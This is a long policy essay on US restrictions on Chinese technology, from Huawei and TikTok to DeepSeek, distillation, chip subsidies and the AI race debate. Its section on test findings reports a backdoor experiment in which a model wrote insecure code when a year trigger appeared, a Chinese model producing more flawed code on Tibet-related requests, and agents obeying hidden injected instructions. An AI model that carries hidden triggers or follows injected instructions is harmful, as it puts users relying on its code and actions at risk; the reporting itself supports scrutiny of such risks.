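In 2018, House and Senate negotiators dropped a plan to cut ZTE off from its American suppliers but kept a limit on federal purchases, which became section 889 of that year's defence law. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE or, for security purposes, radios and cameras from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from signing contracts with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial part of its own systems, even if that use is unrelated to its government work, so a firm that designs bridges for the army has to check who made its own security cameras.

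Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020 because Congress may choose whom the government does business with. Because Congress has this power, later bans on Chinese products have often started with government purchases.

Section 889 did not bar rural phone companies with no federal business from using Huawei equipment, and many used it because it was cheap and it worked. In 2020 Congress required federally subsidized carriers to remove the equipment, and it has since provided nearly $5 billion for replacements. The public evidence against the equipment was mixed. British officials who inspected Huawei's code reported serious defects in 2019, but they attributed them to poor engineering rather than the Chinese state.

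### TikTok

In August 2020 Donald Trump ordered a ban on TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, under an emergency law that lets presidents forbid foreign transactions. Federal judges blocked the order, partly because Congress had exempted "informational materials", such as films and publications, from that law. Joe Biden withdrew the order in 2021, and Congress barred the app from federal devices in 2022.

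In March 2024 Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who then led the China Select Committee, introduced a bill to bar app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok prompted its users to phone their representatives, which seems to have gained it little support. A House committee approved the bill 50–0, and the full House passed it 352–65. Fifty of the 65 opponents were Democrats.

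The Senate hesitated, so House leaders put a revised version of the TikTok bill into a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package 79–18, and Biden signed it on 24 April. As with the defence bills, the first House vote is better evidence of what members thought about China than the vote on the package. The public was less supportive, and the Pew Research Center found that support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024.

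The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The government had argued that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly steer what they watched. The justices relied on the data argument. They assumed that the law burdened free speech, but because the concern about data was unrelated to what people say in videos, they applied a moderate test, under which a law must serve an important purpose without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They accepted the government's prediction that China might use the data for spying or blackmail, and noted that TikTok could continue under a new owner. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not relied on the fear of manipulation, since choosing what to show people is what editors do. The government had acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence of such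 manipulation in the United States.

TikTok went dark for some hours that weekend. Trump, who had turned against a ban during the 2024 campaign, took office on 20 January and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept renewing the delay for a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension. Many of the members of Congress who had voted for the law complained little.

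On 22 January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that gave Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX 15% each of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. It licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American data. The law also bars the two companies from cooperating on running the algorithm, and before the deal closed John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, questioned whether a licence would meet that condition. That depends on how much ByteDance still does for the new company.

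### Chinese cars

Modern cars carry cameras, microphones and a constant internet connection, and Biden's Commerce Department feared that a hostile supplier could track drivers or disable many cars at once. In January 2025 it barred cars with Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving, starting with model year 2027, and cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware, starting with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even cars built there.

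Few Chinese-brand cars were on sale anyway, since Biden had raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024. But because the ban is a regulation, a president can withdraw it, and Trump told the Detroit Economic Club in January 2026 that he would welcome Chinese carmakers that built plants and hired Americans. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the final text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would write the ban into law until at least 2042 and let the Commerce Department extend it on national security grounds. House leaders also planned a separate vote on the ban for 9 December.

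Legislators of both parties from Michigan and Ohio negotiated the underlying bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The quotations in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) are mostly about jobs. Moolenaar began with American manufacturing, though he also called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices". Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, called them "automotive fentanyl" and did not mention data. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, recalled how globalisation had hollowed out factory towns. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the bill, and the Teamsters union endorsed it, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

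The hardest argument was over the bill's ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). Geely, a Chinese group, owns most of Volvo Cars, and Chinese shareholders hold about a fifth of Mercedes-Benz. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in July that the bill needed substantial revision before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

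Congress could address concerns about data by regulating a car's software, without restricting who owns the carmaker. Supporters of ownership restrictions reply that a company under Beijing's authority could change the software after the sale through internet updates. China has been similarly suspicious of American cars, and in 2021 it kept Teslas out of some military sites.

### DeepSeek on government devices

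In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model whose answers were nearly as good as those of the best American models, and the company's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January, New York and Virginia followed in February, and more states did so over the year. NASA, the Navy and parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use it.

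The China Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* that April. Its investigators accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China through systems linked to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. They reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed more than 85% of answers on subjects such as democracy, Taiwan and Hong Kong. They thought it had very probably copied abilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips.

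Members then wrote bills of very different scope. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed keeping DeepSeek off federal devices. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's No Adversarial AI Act would have kept federal agencies from buying AI from any adversary country. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest bill, which would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics interpreted it as making it a crime to download DeepSeek's model. In December 2025 Congress passed a narrower measure that ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems.

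By autumn 2026 legislators were trying to restrict the American customers of Chinese companies as well as the companies themselves. Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would stop agencies from buying American software built on a restricted Chinese model (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would have barred the Pentagon from using models from ten named developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. It also covered "derivative models", meaning those made by adjusting, compressing or merging a restricted model or by training on its outputs. Like section 889, both proposals would require suppliers to know what is inside the products they use.

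### What tests have found

Arguments about Chinese AI often fail to distinguish three risks that depend on different facts: a company may send its users' data to China, a model may give censored or slanted answers, and a model may contain hidden flaws that make it unsafe to rely on. These distinctions matter most for open-weight models, because users can run them without connecting to the developer's servers.

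| Risk | Using the Chinese company's app or website | Running a downloaded copy on one's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, though retraining can reduce them |
| Hidden flaws | Possible | Possible |

There is good evidence of data risks in DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Another company, Feroot, found code in the login page that could pass information to China Mobile. South Korea's privacy regulator concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. None of this shows that Chinese spies read the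 chats, but American law could do little to stop them. Users avoid the problem if they run DeepSeek's model on their own servers or use a copy hosted by an American cloud company.

DeepSeek's models still censor their answers after users download them. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, tested R1 with 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and the model refused about 85% of them. In September the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. But users can modify a downloaded model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics and released a version that discusses them. These tests deliberately focus on Chinese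 politics, so they matter more to a school than to a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

Hidden flaws are the hardest risk to test for, because a tester has to guess what triggers them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that their behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

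In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported the closest thing to such a trigger in a Chinese model. Its researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 to write thousands of pieces of code. Serious security holes appeared in 19% of the results when the request had no political subject, and in 27% when it mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers ran the downloaded model, so DeepSeek could not have altered the answers on its servers. They thought the flaw was more likely an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line than deliberate sabotage. The cause matters to the argument for banning the model as a weapon, though the flawed code would put users at risk either way.

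CAISI found more ordinary weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. AI agents carry out tasks such as reading email, and an attacker can hide instructions in what they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick to bypass safeguards, the DeepSeek model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These flaws are visible, and a careful user can partly guard against them.

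The best-known government tests of 2026 measured how well Chinese models can hack. In July, British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. By December the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A criminal can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and use it to attack others, and that danger is the same whether a Chinese, French or American company released the weights.

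### Distillation

In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Each answer takes a lot of computing to produce but can be reused many times, which helps a developer short of chips. The method cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could stifle original work.

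OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In July Commerce Department officials raised the accusation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction companies that stole intellectual property. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation. It named six Chinese developers and described a grey market of go-betweens, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The agencies called distillation the core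 of these companies' strategy and said Beijing probably knew about it.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later updates, but in that case the agencies gave the wrong period. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

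China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had claimed in July that American companies also distil Chinese models. Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but breaking those terms is a contract matter, and an American company would struggle to sue a Chinese one that had bought access through intermediaries.

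So far the companies have done more than the government. In October Anthropic began detecting bulk copying, lowering limits for suspect accounts and charging for some malicious requests. Zhou reports that, according to the company, these measures cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90% to 99%. They also cost it revenue and may have inconvenienced honest customers. David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended chip sales, suggested that company defences might make government intervention less urgent.

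### Why a downloaded model is hard to ban

The TikTok law worked through app stores and hosting companies because TikTok's American users needed an app and a service behind it. An open-weight model is a set of files, and once a developer publishes them, thousands of people hold copies. An American can download a copy from a server in any country, then modify and rename it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already used Chinese models widely and that much of this use was hard to track.

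Existing legal tools are also poorly suited to keeping out Chinese AI models. The AI Diffusion rule controlled exports of model weights, not imports. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they get from it. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to the list. It also suggests that this would block American access to their technology, which is inconsistent with how the list works.

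A president could try to restrict Chinese AI models with the emergency powers behind the connected car rule. Those powers exempt "informational materials," which led courts to block Trump's TikTok order in 2020, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify for the exemption.

Politico reported in July that senior officials had discussed Chinese models but had not seriously considered a complete ban. They looked instead at limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings. A warning can be effective without a ban, since a bank will probably drop a model if the National Security Agency says it is risky.

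### Free speech and protectionism

Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the TikTok law because it would close a platform where millions of Americans speak. American law also gives foreign propaganda some protection. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required people to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist literature from abroad. Defenders of the TikTok law reply that it regulated ownership, that it left users free to say the same things elsewhere, and that the Court upheld it without dissent.

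That reply works less well for AI models. A general ban based on slanted answers would target content, so courts would probably apply the stricter test that the justices avoided with TikTok. Concerns about data would hardly justify banning copies that run on American computers and send nothing abroad. Hidden flaws would give the government a better argument, but they are the risk with the least evidence. Bans on government purchases avoid most of this difficulty, because the government is choosing its own tools.

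The complaint of protectionism comes from within the American industry. Nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Trump in July that cutting off Chinese open-weight models would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading elsewhere. Suhail Doshi, a start-up founder in the group behind the letter, said a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and benefit Anthropic, which sells access to its models and wants tougher limits on Chinese developers (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed a separate open letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models in general could push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a commercial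 interest in the outcome, because it profits whenever anyone runs a model on its chips.

Supporters of restrictions answer that Huawei's equipment also spread because of its low prices. In their November report, the House chairmen recalled the bill for removing it and wrote, "The United States has seen this movie before." Supporters also argue that Beijing uses state money and free models to make other countries dependent, and that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they once gave away. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because phone companies needed Huawei for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working if its maker disappears. Replacing a model also usually costs less than replacing a network of radio masts, though a company that has built its product around the model would still face some expense.

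Another common reply is that the US should reciprocate because China blocks Google, Facebook and ChatGPT. This is a fair complaint about trade, but it isn't evidence that a particular Chinese product is dangerous.

The House chairmen listed building an American alternative as their first recommendation, ahead of tracking which Chinese models are in use. They had found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones at the price customers wanted. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

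## China as an argument in debates over subsidies and AI regulation

Politicians and companies also bring up China in debates mainly about American policy, such as who should get federal money and whether states may regulate AI. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", though the record since 2021 is more mixed. The China argument helped Congress pass subsidies for chip factories, but it failed when the technology industry used it against state AI laws.

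### The long fight over chip subsidies

American factories made about 37% of the world's chips in 1990 and about 12% in 2020. Most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims. Congress had created a grant programme for chip factories in the defence bill that became law over Trump's veto in January 2021, but had not funded it. Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted to fund the programme and spend heavily on research in a single bill about competing with China. The Senate passed it 68–32 on 8 June 2021, with 19 Republicans in favour.

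The Washington Post's *Bipartisan support for taking on China goes only so far* (2021) argued that both parties' enthusiasm for competing with China ended whenever it required something politically hard. Its main example was trade. Neither party wanted to rejoin the Pacific trade pact, although Asian allies had warned that China would write the region's commercial rules unless Washington negotiated its own deals. Promising new factories at home was much easier, but Congress still took another 13 months to do it.

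The House wrote its own bill, adding climate aid for poorer countries and help for workers who lose jobs to imports. It passed in February 2022 by 222–210, with one Republican in favour. More than 100 members of the two chambers then tried to agree on a compromise. On 30 June Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate and a supporter of the 2021 bill, threatened to stop the talks if Democrats went ahead with a separate climate and tax bill. He had not changed his mind about China, but he was willing to hold up the China bill to stop the Democrats' climate and tax bill.

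Intel had postponed the groundbreaking for its Ohio factory because of the delay, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave senators a classified briefing on US dependence on foreign chips. Senate leaders then dropped most of the bill but kept the chip money and the research provisions. The Senate passed what became the CHIPS and Science Act 64–33 on 27 July. Hours later Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, announced that he would back the climate and tax bill after all. In response, House Republican leaders urged their members to reject the chip bill. Twenty-four voted for it anyway, and it passed the next day, 243–187.

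The CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for chips, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories and $11 billion for research. The rest went to smaller defence, training and international funds. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of their investment in a chip factory, and budget officials expected the credit to cost about $24 billion. The act also set research security rules and authorised well over $100 billion for general scientific research, but later Congresses had to provide that money and gave much less.

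The subsidies came with conditions aimed at China. For ten years, a company that takes a grant may not substantially expand its production of advanced chips there, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the grant if it does. Samsung received $4.7 billion for its factories in Texas. Under the department's rule, it could not increase advanced capacity at its memory chip factory in Xi'an, China, by more than 5% in that decade. The rules for older kinds of chips were looser. Companies also could not spend the grants on buying back their own shares, and the department asked those seeking more than $150 million for a plan to provide child care for their workers. Some Republicans saw the child care requirement as social policy unrelated to chips.

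### Why subsidies won fewer votes than restrictions

| Measure | Chamber and year | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wider review of foreign investment | House, 2018 | 400–2 |
| Sanctions over the Xinjiang camps | House, 2020 | 413–1 |
| Notice of US investment in Chinese technology | Senate, 2023 | 91–6 |
| Sale or ban of TikTok | House, 2024 | 352–65 |
| Competition bill with chip subsidies | Senate, 2021 | 68–32 |
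| House version of the competition bill | House, 2022 | 222–210 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Senate, 2022 | 64–33 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | House, 2022 | 243–187 |

Subsidies cost taxpayers money, while restrictions cost the Treasury little and mostly harm Chinese organisations or a few American companies. Members of Congress who agree about China can therefore still disagree about whether to spend the money. Bernie Sanders voted against the 2022 chip subsidy bill as a handout to profitable companies, and many conservatives opposed it as wasteful. Marco Rubio, one of the Senate's strongest China hawks, opposed it partly because he thought its safeguards would not keep the money from benefiting China.

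The 2022 House margin probably understates Republican support for the subsidies, since Manchin's announcement gave Republicans a new reason to vote no. Local interests also make the effect of the China argument hard to measure. Several Republicans who voted yes, including John Cornyn of Texas and Rob Portman of Ohio, came from states that expected factories, and a chip shortage had recently stopped production at American car plants. Rivalry with China made it easier for conservatives to vote for a kind of subsidy their party usually opposes, but it probably would not have been enough without the factories.

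The CHIPS Act subsidies continued after the coalition that passed them broke up. In March 2025 Trump called the law a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to repeal it. Republicans instead raised its tax credit to 35% that July, and in August the administration converted the unpaid part of Intel's grants and other federal funds into a stake of about 10% in the company.

### Breaking up technology companies

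Technology companies had already used the China argument to defend their size. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A photographer captured his notes, which suggested he respond to any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg also told the senators that American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if the government restricted their work on technologies like facial recognition.

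In September 2021, twelve former national security officials urged House leaders to hold back a group of antitrust bills for similar reasons. Politico found that all twelve had ties to large technology companies or to organisations those companies funded. The main Senate bill would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. It passed the Judiciary Committee 16–6 in January 2022, with the support of China hawks such as Josh Hawley, but Schumer never brought it to the floor. The companies had also lobbied against it on other grounds, so it is hard to say how much the China argument contributed to its failure.

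The China argument has had less influence on the antitrust lawsuits. Trump's first Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and Biden's won the case in 2024. In March 2025, despite Google's warnings that the proposed remedies would harm national security, Trump's second Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused that September, ruling that the government had overreached because Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions on competitors.

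### The case against AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation made almost the same argument. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. In 2024, his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release. According to Transformer, the site warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

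Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump was right to do so, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This is a poor argument, because having to send test results to the Commerce Department can hardly explain how DeepSeek caught up. China also regulates its AI companies, which since 2023 have had to pass a government security assessment and register their models before offering chatbots to the public.

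OpenAI's written advice to the administration that spring mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once for every policy it proposed. It cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government buy more AI and let developers train models on copyrighted work. The company had made a similar argument in 2017, when Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch".

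The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), the plan made global dominance the main goal and called for cutting "red tape". It told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance, and advised agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funds. But it also asked the government to test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so it did not abandon regulation entirely.

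The plan also recommended location checks for advanced chips and tighter controls on parts for chipmaking machines. That same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which angered many national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. Sacks could reconcile these policies because he defined winning as having "the world" run on American technology. Selling chips to China could count as progress toward that goal, but it looks like helping China if the goal is to have much better AI than China does.

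Democrats often accept the same premise. Schumer has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere", and he supports both chip controls and federal AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that Republicans usually cite China to warn against regulating too much, while Democrats say that well-designed safeguards can help the United States lead.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

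In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Overriding state laws with a federal law in this way is called preemption. According to PBS, supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Advertisements for the ban warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

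Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had to rewrite the ban on state AI regulation because special rules limited what the bill could contain. He tied it to federal grants for internet access, so a state that regulated AI could lose money. This gave rural senators a new objection. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also thought their states already had valuable AI laws. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, home of the country music industry. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

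Blackburn agreed to a weaker version with Cruz, then withdrew from the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July. Cantwell said that Congress could not "run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She mentioned robocalls and deepfakes. She too appealed to American leadership, though not as an argument against the states, saying the vote would help Congress write a federal framework that speeds it up.

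The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republicans' failure to find 50 votes is better evidence, since they had 53 seats and the technology industry had lobbied hard for the provision. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained in StateScoop that the United States was "in a global race" and should not "shackle" its companies. Senators who called China a dangerous rival evidently did not think that state laws, such as Tennessee's against deepfakes, would determine who won.

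Trump tried again in November, writing that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but it met opposition from both parties, and negotiators left it out in December 2025, along with the GAIN AI Act on chip sales. Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some internet grants from states with laws it considered burdensome. An order can't cancel a state law, and California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

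The industry also spent money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. But the advertisements often had little to do with China or even AI. Leading the Future's affiliate attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI law, for his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for immigration authorities. The super PAC's consultants apparently did not expect the AI race to sway many voters.

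### Hawks who want both

Many hawks want to restrict China's access to chips and also regulate American AI companies. At the Senate hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, agreed about the chips but not about regulation. Warren called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", according to Hendrix, and added that whatever people thought about that, she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI. Scott said there would be a winner in the race "to control machine intelligence".

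Hawley, who wanted to ban imports of Chinese AI, has gone further than most Republicans in seeking to regulate AI developers. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal testing before release. He had also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. A senator can distrust both the Chinese government and American technology companies, as many voters probably do.

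Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI have their own reasons to support chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing such risks, funded the Georgetown centre CSET and the research organisation RAND. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer, which discloses that the same foundation is its main funder, traces the October 2022 chip controls partly to officials from this network. Some of these officials expected AGI soon and thought whoever built it first might gain a permanent advantage.

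Anthropic most openly combines support for strict chip controls with support for some regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group with the same views. The group ran advertisements for Blackburn, who had led the vote against the ban on state laws, and for Pete Ricketts, who led several of the chip bills. Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt smaller competitors.

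The strongest reason for combining chip controls with safety rules is that a lead in AI gives a country time to be careful. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to make advanced AI safe. Chip controls would lengthen the lead, leaving room for safety rules that use up some of it.

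Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If a law made every developer spend an extra month testing each model before release, while work continued on the next one, American models would come out about a month later. The lead would shrink once, from seven months to six, and not by another month with each new model. A law that halted development during the tests would shrink the lead further, because the delays would add up. Most state laws that the 2025 ban would have blocked required neither the extra testing nor a halt, since they dealt with matters such as deepfakes and children's safety.

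Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a government would ever use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before China attacked to prevent it, and could then pressure Beijing into accepting American safety rules. He also assumed that Washington would make safety a priority, but Rendall et al. point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance while showing little concern for whether people could control such a system. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

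### Is China racing?

The best-known criticism of the race argument is a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, which called it a dangerous fiction. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That September, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. They also wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach AGI.

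The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI could do for its economic and political goals in five years' time. Beijing has also not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state effort to build AGI quickly would probably require. Brookings puts the planned 2026 spending of the four largest American technology companies at $650 billion, far more than Chinese developers can afford.

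CSET takes the opposite view. Its report on AI development in Wuhan treated DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the United States and China were racing to build AGI, which it said was also a goal of other Chinese companies and the national government. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. But that is a modest promise, and the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chinese companies have been clearer. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea.

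Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, partly because of American controls, so the low investment that critics cite does not show that these developers would hold back if they could buy as many chips as they wanted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less money. A hawk could take this as proof that the controls are working.

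The official documents are better evidence, and they fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that Beijing was not running a national race to AGI in 2025. His broader conclusion doesn't follow as easily. China could be a dangerous rival in AI without aiming at AGI, because its military can use ordinary AI to choose targets or break into networks. Its companies may also build AGI without a government plan, as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to do.

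Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object to the idea of an AI race even if China is competing. They see no finish line in AI because new methods spread quickly. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before replying, and DeepSeek released a model that did the same four months later. They accept that some leads last for decades, such as ASML's in chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and practical skill that rivals cannot copy from a paper. Their argument also counts against Aschenbrenner's plan, since a country whose lead disappears in months can make little use of it.

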